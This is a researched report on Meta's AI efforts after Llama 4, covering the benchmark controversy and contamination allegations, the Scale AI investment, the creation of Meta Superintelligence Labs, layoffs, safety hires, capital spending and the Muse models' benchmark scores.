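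Later tests at least partly support him. Digits, an accounting-software company, reported in *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* that it had retested Scout with a newer version of vLLM. The developers had fixed several problems, including an error in how vLLM handled one step of the model's attention calculation. Scout's accuracy on the company's own benchmark rose from 46.4% to 51.9%, overtaking the older Llama 3.3, though its rate of invented answers also rose, from 0.46% to 0.58%. Unsloth found that Meta had changed one of Scout's settings in its official files, so not every problem was in third-party software.

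Compression probably mattered less. Vals AI ran both models with each weight stored in eight bits, while Meta's scores came from 16-bit versions. But Maverick scored only slightly lower at Vals AI than in Meta's results, and vLLM's tests of Maverick gave practically identical results in eight-bit and 16-bit formats.

Together, innocent explanations could account for much of Scout's gap, though nobody has shown how much each contributed. They don't excuse the gap on LMArena, which came from Meta deliberately tuning a separate model for conversation rather than from a software fault. Meta also chose to release Llama 4 before the programs most people would use to run it were ready.

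### Coding and long documents

Much of the disappointment with Llama 4 came from tests that Meta had not reported. In one user's test on Aider polyglot, a set of 225 coding tasks, Maverick scored 16%, well below DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI lists the same score. On SWE-bench, where models fix real problems in existing software, Maverick scored 18.4% in Vals AI's test, ninth of the 10 models Vals AI had tested.

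These scores are poor, but they don't contradict Meta's. Meta's model card had only two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and a set of short Python exercises called MBPP. Both consist mainly of tasks that require small, self-contained programs. A model may write these well and still struggle to edit a large existing program. Maverick's 43.4% on LiveCodeBench was accurate, but a reader who took it as a measure of the model's usefulness to a working programmer would have been too optimistic.

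The same is true of long documents, though Meta promised far more for them in its marketing. In the Fiction.live test, Maverick was no better than Llama 3.3 at following long stories, and Scout was worse. Meta's model card did include one demanding long-context test, in which a model reads a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, then translates between it and English. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the translation's character sequences match those of a human translation.

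Given half the book, Maverick scored 54.0 when translating into Kalamang and 46.4 into English. With the whole book, it scored 50.8 and 46.7. Scout's scores fell a little in both directions. So the models could use a long text, but the second half of the book did not help them much on this test. Meta's launch announcement also included scores for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. The model card gave no scores for other companies' models or for Meta's earlier ones, whose 128,000-token context Meta treated as too short.

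Most customers also could not use anything close to 10 million tokens at first. Cloudflare initially limited Scout to 131,000. The AI writer Andriy Burkov, quoted in VentureBeat, called the 10-million-token context "virtual" because Scout's training texts were much shorter. That is a little unfair, since a model can sometimes handle longer texts than it was trained on.

Choosing favorable benchmarks is common in AI marketing, and it's a lesser offense than reporting false scores. It also helps explain why opinions of Llama 4 differed so much. Nathan Lambert, who had called the Arena results fake, thought the released Maverick was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone. Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's combined index at its release.

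### The anonymous post

The allegation that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions began on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum popular in North America. Someone claiming to work on the model wrote that it had repeatedly fallen short of the best open models. The writer said company leaders then suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, to get presentable scores before a deadline at the end of April. The writer claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

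The post spread to Reddit and X within a day or so of the launch. VentureBeat called it unverified and noted that Reddit users doubted it was real. In the translation Neowin published, the writer says leaders suggested the practice and calls it unacceptable, but does not describe anyone doing it. The post included no internal documents and named no benchmarks.

One of its claims can be roughly checked. The writer had heard that Meta's "VP of AI" had resigned for the same reason, presumably meaning Joelle Pineau, who had announced her departure the week before. Pineau, however, worked in Meta's separate research lab, not in GenAI, and her farewell message expressed "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude" for her managers. The message alone proves little, since people are often polite when they leave a job. But she also promoted Llama 4's release that weekend, which would be hard to explain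 if she had resigned in protest over it.

Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, writing that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that." DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies* reports that Licheng Yu, a research manager who led part of Llama 4's post-training, also denied that the team had overfitted to test sets, meaning tuned the model to the test questions at the expense of general ability. That account is a republished summary of a Chinese article, so it is weaker evidence than Al-Dahle's own statement. Both men were defending their own work, but they made specific denials under their own names, while the accusation remains anonymous.

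Outside tests offer a little support for the accusation. On April 7, Vals AI's *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025) reported a large gap between Llama 4's results on public and private benchmarks. Maverick came fifth of 27 models on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are public, but 28th of 34 on a private test about taxes and 37th of 54 on one about contracts. A model that had memorized public tests would produce this pattern.

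A model that was simply better at science than at tax law would show the same gap. Vals AI also counted MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, among the tests that showed the gap, and Maverick came last of 32 models on it. But the original MedQA has been public for years, so Maverick should have done better on it if Meta had been training Llama 4 on every well-known test it could find.

The re-tests that cleared Meta of swapping models can't settle this question, because a model that has memorized the answers will get the same high score no matter who runs the test.

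LiveCodeBench is more helpful because its problems are dated. Meta used problems from October 2024 to February 2025, and reported that its pre-training data ended in August 2024 (pre-training is the first and largest stage of training). Maverick scored 43.4%, compared with 27.7% for the largest Llama 3.1. If Meta's dates are right, Maverick could not have seen those problems during pre-training, so its improvement in programming was probably real. This doesn't rule out the allegation in the post, since Meta could have added newer problems during post-training.

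### Contamination without cheating

A model can also learn test questions without anyone intending it. People post benchmark questions and answers online, and developers collect text from the web to train their models. Researchers call this overlap between training data and tests contamination. Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion, so the training data for at least one of them very likely included some benchmark questions.

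Earlier models had certainly been trained on some benchmark material. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites the GPT-3 paper as flagging more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks, and Meta's own Llama 2 paper as finding significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. If Al-Dahle meant that Meta had never deliberately trained on test sets, some accidental contamination in Llama 4 would not contradict him. Such contamination could still have raised the published scores.

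Meta did not release information that would help outsiders judge the extent of any manipulation. The *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an assessment of AI developers by the Stanford research center CRFM, credited Meta for publishing Llama 4's benchmark results. It gave no credit for reproducibility, because Meta had not shared the code and prompts behind the results, and none for disclosing the overlap between its training data and the tests.

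*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, warns that a search that finds no contamination does not prove the training data were clean, because the result depends on the method and on how much access the searcher had. Simple searches for matching text can miss reworded questions. But Meta had the training data and could have run such a search on Llama 4, as it had for Llama 2.

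## How did Meta rebuild its AI organization after Llama 4?

Within three months of launching Llama 4, Mark Zuckerberg had put an outsider in charge of Meta's AI work and started hiring a new team to build its next models. Yann LeCun and Zuckerberg have both explained why, emphasizing different failures.

LeCun connected the change to the benchmark results. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved and then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization." The Decoder also quoted LeCun as saying that many people had already left and others would follow.

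Zuckerberg gave his own account in October 2026, when he and Alexandr Wang appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), he told Collison that Llama 4's "trajectory" had disappointed the company. That complaint was about the quality of the models, not how honestly Meta had reported their scores.

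Zuckerberg's reason for sidelining the GenAI organization affects how we should judge Meta. If he did it because Llama 4 was weak, and not because he thought the organization had fudged its results, the next team had no particular reason to be more careful with its benchmarks. He may have had both motives, but the people he went on to hire were mostly experts in the kind of model Meta lacked, which fits his own explanation better.

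### The call and the memo

In April 2025 Wang was running Scale AI, which he had cofounded in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT. He told Collison that he was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. Zuckerberg remembered the call lasting about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

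According to Witman, Wang argued that Meta didn't need many people, as long as they were very good, an idea Zuckerberg summed up as "talent density." Wang also thought Meta should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was prepared to rebuild the team and needed somebody who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. The episode notes in *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) call the result a "complete talent reboot."

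Accounts differ slightly on the date of the first call about the Scale deal. Wang gave another interview that month, to the podcaster David Senra, which appeared in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026). In that account, the deal took five or six weeks from the first call, which would put the call in early May, since the companies announced the deal on June 12. Witman puts the call in April, shortly after the Llama 4 launch. A call in the last days of April would nearly fit both accounts, but a call in launch week would have come more than nine weeks before the deal.

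This is minor, but it's a reminder that both stories are recollections. Zuckerberg and Wang told them 18 months later, while promoting Meta's new products, and each had an interest in making the reorganization sound well planned.

### What Meta bought from Scale AI

Scale supplies human labor for training AI. It began by hiring workers to draw boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos, which taught self-driving cars to recognize them, and its customers included General Motors and Toyota. It later found a new market in language models. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Scale helped developers refine their training data and test their models' performance, and that it claimed to serve every leading large language model, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

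Meta took a 49% stake. Reports of the price vary from $14.3 billion to around $15 billion, but the law firm that advised Scale, Wilson Sonsini (2025), put it at $14.35 billion. That agrees with Scale's statement that the deal valued it at over $29 billion:

$$\frac{\$14.35 \text{ billion}}{0.49} \approx \$29.3 \text{ billion}$$

A price of $15 billion would imply a valuation of more than $30 billion.

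Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) described the stake as a minority, non-voting one, paid for in cash. Meta therefore owned nearly half of Scale but had no shareholder vote. Wang, however, kept his seat on Scale's board. This put him in an awkward position because Meta and Scale also agreed to expand their business together, so he would be a director of one company while leading the part of the other that needed its data.

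Wilson Sonsini wrote that Scale would distribute the proceeds from Meta's deal to its shareholders and "vested equity holders," mainly employees who had already earned their shares or options. Both groups would also keep their holdings. All Global News' *Meta's $14.3B Scale AI Deal*, a weak source because it rewrites a TechCrunch report, describes the payment as a dividend rather than a purchase of their shares.

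According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, investors had valued all of Scale at $13.8 billion the year before, less than Meta paid for 49% of it.

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI rather than the whole company because it wanted to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition, according to CNBC reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025). Other large technology companies had already absorbed startups' leaders without buying the startups. Microsoft hired the chief executive and key staff of Inflection AI, Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI, and Amazon did the same with Adept. Axios noted that regulators might object to the Scale deal anyway.

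Meta also got priority access to Scale's data operations, but it seems to have wanted Wang more. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to go with him. Jason Droege, previously Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive, and the company's future was uncertain.

Scale's other customers had good reason to worry, because a developer that orders training data shows its supplier what it is trying to teach its models, and Meta now owned half of Scale. Droege promised that Scale would keep serving everyone, but *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*, from the aggregator Particle.news, reported that Google and Microsoft were shifting away from Scale over concerns about their proprietary data. An aggregator's report is thin evidence of how much business Scale lost. Still, Meta could easily have foreseen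 the reaction, and it went ahead at a price that makes little sense if it mainly wanted a healthy data-labeling company.

Opinions differ on whether Wang was worth it. LeCun said he learned fast but had no experience of research or of what attracts researchers. Zuckerberg valued Wang's experience across the industry. Scale had helped develop almost every leading model, so Wang had seen more of the industry than most people who had spent their careers at a single lab.

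### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff on June 30, 2025. Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) printed the full text. MSL included all of Meta's teams working on foundation models and AI products, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), which LeCun had founded in 2013, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Its goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone," with superintelligence meaning AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks.

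Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Nat Friedman, who had run the software-hosting site GitHub and then an investment firm, joined as his partner to lead AI products and applied research. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* reports that Zuckerberg had arranged to buy part of the venture fund Friedman ran with Daniel Gross so that he could hire both men. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Meta had also tried to buy that company, but Sutskever had refused.

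The memo also named 11 researchers and engineers, recruited partly with very large pay offers, and briefly described each one's past work. Seven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. According to those descriptions, eight had worked on reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or the reasoning side of Google's Gemini. Meta still had no reasoning model of its own after Llama 4, and Zuckerberg was hiring to fill that gap.

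None of the 11 descriptions mentions safety work, and Zuckerberg didn't mention safety anywhere else in the memo. It was a recruitment announcement, so the omission proves little about his priorities, but it suggests what he thought would excite his staff.

One of the 11, Shengjia Zhao, became MSL's chief scientist in late July. Zhao had coauthored the original ChatGPT research paper and been a key researcher on o1, according to Fortune (2025). Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had been the lab's lead scientist "from day one" and that Meta was only formalizing the role. For the next few months, Meta also had a chief AI scientist, LeCun, who thought MSL was working on the wrong technology.

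### What happened to GenAI and Behemoth

In the June memo, Zuckerberg planned to work on two generations of models at once. The existing teams would continue with Llama 4.1 and 4.2, intended to power the Meta AI assistant, while a small new group would try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so." He didn't mention Behemoth, which Meta had repeatedly delayed.

The arrangement lasted about seven weeks. BTW Media's *Meta AI reorganisation under new Superintelligence Labs* reported that in August Wang divided MSL into four teams and Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, which had succeeded part of the GenAI organization. Responsibility for the large models, including Llama, passed to TBD Lab, a new unit under Wang. Within five months of the Llama 4 launch, the division that built it no longer controlled Meta's main models. In a memo quoted in The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires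 at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Wang described TBD Lab as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models to achieve superintelligence."

Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* describes the new division of labor. The name of the infrastructure team's leader in the table comes from *Meta AI Organization Chart*, an anonymously compiled document. The last column covers the job cuts Meta made two months later.

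| Team | Leader | Work | Job cuts in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models | No |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research | Yes |
| Products and applied research | Nat Friedman | Putting models into consumer products | Yes |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Computing infrastructure | Yes |

Meta seems to have abandoned Behemoth without announcing it. By January 2026, The Decoder was reporting that Meta was developing two new models, code-named Mango and Avocado, and MSL's releases have been named Muse. Wang told Senra that after founding MSL, his team had to assemble the technical systems and datasets before it could train a frontier model. That sounds like the fresh start he had recommended.

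MSL's growth also slowed. In August Meta limited hiring while it planned its 2026 headcount, and Wang's staff began meeting weekly to consider urgent exceptions. Wang denied on X that the company was pulling back, writing that it was "truly only investing more and more" in MSL. By then he was overseeing thousands of people, according to Fortune (2025), whereas his April memo described a small team.

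### The October layoffs

On October 22, 2025, Wang told staff that Meta would cut roughly 600 jobs in MSL. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) first reported the cuts, based on an internal memo, and Meta confirmed them the same day, according to the Associated Press report *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (ClickOrlando, 2025). Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* cites a CNBC figure of about 3,000 people remaining in MSL, so Meta eliminated about one job in six. Meta encouraged the affected employees to apply for other positions within the company and expected most to find one.

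Wang presented the smaller team as a way to reduce bureaucracy. He wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and that each person would be "more load-bearing." This applied the earlier argument for talent density to people who already worked at Meta.

The evidence that the October layoffs were a punishment for Llama 4 is weak. Reuters tied the June reorganization to the model's bad reception and the departure of senior staff, but made no such connection for the layoffs. FAIR lost jobs even though a different organization, GenAI, had built Llama 4. Some of GenAI's former employees may well have been working in the product and infrastructure teams by then, but Meta hasn't said how many of them lost their jobs.

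TBD Lab lost nobody in the layoffs and was still hiring, so the cuts shifted more of Meta's AI work from longer-serving employees to a small group of recent recruits.

### Who left, and was it because of Llama 4?

LeCun is the most famous person to leave after the reorganization. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that he had told colleagues he planned to start his own company. LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, until the reorganization placed him under Wang, who was 28 (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*). He was openly irritated, telling the Financial Times, "You don't tell a researcher what to do ..."

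LeCun's deeper disagreement with Meta was about technology. He wanted to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and spatial data and can then predict the results of actions. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is based on V-JEPA, a world-model design he developed at Meta. He called MSL's recruits "completely LLM-pilled" and suspected that people at Meta would prefer him to keep his doubts about language models to himself. He said staying had become "politically difficult."

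Llama 4 contributed to LeCun's exit only indirectly. Its failure led Zuckerberg to bet even more heavily on language models and to hire Wang, and LeCun objected to both decisions. He has not said he left over the benchmark scores. He had also argued for years against relying on language models, and he might have left eventually even if Llama 4 had succeeded.

What happened to Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the GenAI organization and had publicly defended Llama 4, is less clear. The anonymous organization chart puts him in charge of "strategic MSL initiatives" with Amir Frenkel, a vice president from Meta's hardware division. That looks like a demotion for someone who had led the company's main AI models, and it fits LeCun's word "sidelined." But the chart is a weak source. If it is right, Zuckerberg took the models away from Al-Dahle but kept him at Meta, at least for a time, which is hard to reconcile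 with a purge over dishonest results.

Other exits were clearly not caused by Llama 4. Joelle Pineau announced before the launch that she was leaving FAIR. Fergus, who had cofounded the lab with LeCun and then spent five years at Google, replaced her in May 2025. More than half of the first Llama paper's authors left within months of its publication in 2023, according to Smith. Former employees told Sharon Goldman of Fortune that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favored commercial teams over long-term research. Meta had been losing researchers for two years before Llama 4 came out, and those losses may partly explain why it fell behind.

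### Who runs Meta's AI in late 2026

Wang is still Meta's chief AI officer. According to his official company biography, *Alexandr Wang*, he is responsible for Meta's AI vision from concept to execution. The 2026 framework also gives the chief AI officer powers over the release of models. In June 2026, Friedman was still an MSL executive and Fergus was still the head of FAIR.

Wang now says he runs a very flat organization. More than 200 researchers report directly to him, according to Huxiu's summary of his interview with Senra. Wang said he had gone from the hands-on management he practiced at Scale to something more like coaching. He compared AI research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value, rather than building a skyscraper, where progress is steady and planned. If he is right, it makes sense to hire exceptional people and mostly leave them alone, but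 that approach depends heavily on the judgment of individual researchers and of Wang himself.

Meta kept recruiting in small groups. In March 2026 it hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people build AI agents. In August it hired Luke Metz, who had gone from OpenAI to the startup Thinking Machines and back within a short time (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meanwhile the rest of the company shrank. Meta began mass layoffs on May 20, 2026, as it tried to become an "AI-first company," according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those 8,000 employees were roughly a tenth of the 75,945 people Meta had employed in June 2025.

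### Safety and risk-review staff

Some Meta employees review its products for privacy problems and other risks, while others work on the safety of its AI models. Reports of "safety" layoffs at Meta tend not to distinguish between the two groups.

The cuts that can be documented fell on the product reviewers. In the same week as the 600 layoffs, Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for Meta's products, told the company's risk organization that it needed fewer people because software could now do much of their work. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), relaying the New York Times, reported that more than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* connects these teams with Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal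 Trade Commission and says it was unclear whether their jobs were among the 600. They probably weren't, because Protti's organization was separate from MSL, and GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* treats these cuts as a later round.

Protti wrote that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to an automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. Meta has not published the evidence behind this claim. It is plausible for routine checks, which people do inconsistently when they have thousands to do. It is less reassuring for a new kind of product, such as an AI agent with access to someone's email, because automated rules work best on problems reviewers have seen before.

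The trade publication CPO Magazine reported that the risk cuts also included AI safety staff. It dated Protti's memo to October 29, five days after The Week covered it, so it got at least the date wrong. The Week and GRC Report describe the jobs cut as privacy, integrity and compliance roles. The available evidence doesn't show that the October cuts left Meta with fewer people testing its most advanced models.

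The known changes on the model side are mostly additions. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025) reports that Summer Yue, Scale's vice president of research, followed Wang to MSL in July 2025 to work on safety and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* lists her as a director at MSL and Scale's former director of safety and standards. Neither source is strong, but they agree on her move and background.

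A larger group arrived in June 2026 from Virtue AI, a startup that made security tools for companies using AI. Its products included automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and guardrails that check a model's behavior while it runs. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) cited an internal post saying that MSL was hiring three of the founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other members of their team. The post described keeping AI products "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as foundational as Meta built more capable agents. Song became vice president of AI research, according to Hale's *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (2026), so her job extends well beyond safety.

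Li and Song report to Friedman, and Koyejo reports to Fergus. Friedman has mainly been responsible for getting AI into products at MSL. Putting security experts under him lets them build protections into an agent while his engineers are still designing it. The risk is that their manager also wants to ship the product. Whether the benefit outweighs that risk depends on whether someone outside the product team can delay a release, and on whether they ever do.

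It is also unclear who below Wang is in overall charge of model safety. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the company's teams design the principles behind its models' behavior and test them against real situations, but it doesn't name anyone who leads those teams.

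## What did Meta's spending on researchers and computing buy?

In October 2026, eighteen months after Llama 4, a Meta model tied for second place on a widely used independent index. To get there, Meta had made enormous offers to researchers and built huge data centers. The data centers almost certainly cost far more than the offers, although the offers got more attention.

### Researchers

Wang and Zuckerberg offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that "reportedly climbed into the hundreds of millions of dollars" once equity was included, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. That figure is the top of a reported range rather than typical pay. The packages also differ from signing bonuses, which recruits receive at the start, because companies usually hand over equity across several years and its value changes with the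 share price.

Even packages of this size are small compared with Meta's spending on equipment. As a hypothetical example, giving 50 people $200 million each over four years would cost $2.5 billion a year, while Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion. If a researcher's ideas made all that equipment 1% more productive, they would be worth about $720 million a year. This overstates the benefit, because much of the equipment has other uses, such as running Facebook and Instagram. But it helps explain why a company buying so many chips might pay so much for the people who use them.

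Meta's star recruits had help building the new models. Kahn reports that in March 2026 Meta created an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer rather than to Wang. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang. An internal memo described the organization's job as building a "data engine" to improve Meta's models faster. Weiss (2026) writes in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that the unit pulled in engineers to help with data collection that some of them considered mind-numbing.

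MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) linked the hiring of Luke Metz to Meta's three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States.

### Data centers

Meta expects capital expenditures of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Its October earnings report raised the bottom of that range from $130 billion. The middle of the new range is almost double what Meta spent in 2025. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it spends as much as it paid for its stake in Scale AI about every 38 days.

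These figures cover the whole company, not only the Muse models, and include principal payments on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) notes. They look less exceptional next to the rest of the industry. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told clients that she expected technology companies' infrastructure spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. If those totals include Meta, its share was about 18% in both years, so doubling its spending did not buy it a larger share of the industry's computing power.

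Meta can afford this spending, though less comfortably than before. Its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating income also fell by 37%, but without a legal settlement over teenagers' safety, it would have risen from $20.5 billion to $22.9 billion.

Meta (2026) reported total costs and expenses of $51.6 billion for the quarter, up 68%. Without the settlement, they would have risen about 36%, faster than the 26% growth in revenue. Meta plans to shift investment from its money-losing virtual reality business to AI and to create a new class of stock.

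On the *Cheeky Pint* podcast, Zuckerberg recalled that in late 2025 he discussed a check of $100 billion or $200 billion and asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang said that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside "many times" at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of that year. He remembers her saying that "this model has to work" and that a bad one would be "very, very bad in financial terms," Witman reports.

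Wang told this story days after releasing a model that had done well, and that success may have made his account more dramatic. If the story is roughly accurate, Wang knew while leading Meta's AI work that a weak model could seriously damage the company's finances, which gave him a strong incentive to build a good model and also to make a mediocre one look good.

### How close did the Muse models come?

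Artificial Analysis, the firm that had tested Llama 4, runs a set of benchmarks and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Meta gave the firm early access to several Muse models, but the scores in the table are the firm's own measurements. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses to reason before it answers. The firm calls the two highest settings "xhigh" and "max."

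| Date in 2026 | Meta model | Score | Best rival at the time | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | 52 | Three models ahead | Above 52 |
| July 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| October 13 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

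Scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis replaces and reweights its tests as models improve. It launched a new version of the index on August 6, for example, according to a notice on its site. The "max" version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, its regularly updated page on the model, now lists the score as 37 because the index has become harder.

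It is safer to compare each Muse model with the leader in its own row. By that measure, Meta was catching up quickly. It trailed by nine points in July, seven in August, five in September and two in October, and its score rose from 85% to 97% of the leader's.

Muse Spark, the April release, was already a large improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave Llama 4 Maverick 18 points on the same scale. (Maverick's 49 points in 2025 came from an older, easier version of the scale.) Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, filling a gap that had hurt the company since OpenAI introduced o1.

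Artificial Analysis was too generous when it concluded that Muse Spark had essentially closed the gap with the leaders. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published three months later, used a revised index on which the original Muse Spark scored 43 and GPT-5.4 scored 51. One likely reason for the gap is the original model's weakness at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task with many steps. The firm had noticed this weakness in April, and Meta had admitted it in its announcement.

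GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks such as preparing presentations, gives a sense of how large the weakness was. Its ratings work like Arena scores. In April, Muse Spark had 1427 points and GPT-5.4 had 1676, which implies that GPT-5.4 would win 81% of the time. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reported scores on a new version of the test. Muse Spark 1.2 had 1631 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5, had 1852, which still implies a 78% win rate for Opus 5. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 reached 1709. If Opus 5's rating had stayed about the same, its expected win rate would have fallen to around 70%. Meta improved a lot at this kind of work, but so did Anthropic. Meta's overall score made it look closer to the lead than it was on professional tasks.

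Artificial Analysis also asks models factual questions, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Between the original Muse Spark and version 1.2, the hallucination rate fell from 73% to 28%. But the share of questions the model answered correctly also fell, from 45% to 38%, and it attempted 67% of them instead of 95%. The lower hallucination rate therefore reflects fewer wrong guesses rather than greater knowledge. For many users that is still an improvement, since a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

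### The October model and after

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on October 12. The Full version scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to a short news report, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026).

Meta soon lost second place to OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis reported on November 17. On November 9, Meta had released a much smaller model, Muse Ember, which scored 36 on a newer version of the index, the same as Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) put the cost at $0.14 per test task, about a third of Haiku's. But Ember correctly answered only 21.1% of the factual questions, compared with 34.7% for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them.

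Low prices have been one of Meta's clearest advantages. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task at the setting then on sale, while the two rivals with the same score and the closest prices cost about $0.95. The model may not be cheap to run, though, because Meta can sell it at a loss to attract developers. Wang called the pricing "aggressive." Meta also uses discounts to get training data. It offers a much cheaper plan to programmers who let it use their work to improve its models, and Wang said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of them choose it.

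At its "max" setting, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the November index, eight points more than Ember, but it cost $6.95 per task, about 50 times as much as Ember.

### Was it the people or the machines?

Muse Spark is the better evidence that the researchers made a difference. Meta described it as small and fast, and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the company's new training methods match Llama 4 Maverick's performance with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta estimated this by training a series of small models and working out how performance improved with more computation. If the estimate is right, a company with no new chips could have built something much better than Llama 4. Outsiders can't confirm the estimate because Meta hasn't released the small models.

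Additional computing probably mattered more for Muse Wonder. Meta trained the model at Prometheus, a data center that can draw about a gigawatt of power. It credits larger base models (models before the final stages of training) for Muse Wonder's ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. Meta's priority access to Scale AI's data may also have helped. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these contributed, and Meta has an interest in telling investors that its spending on both researchers and computing worked.

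Other companies were catching up too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of labs with a model scoring above 50 rose from two to six between early June and mid-July. One newcomer was Moonshot AI, a much smaller Chinese company, whose Kimi K3 scored 57 a week after Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51. So a company didn't need great wealth to get near the front in 2026, though Meta may have needed it because it was starting again with a new team and wanted to serve billions of users.

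### Did people use the models?

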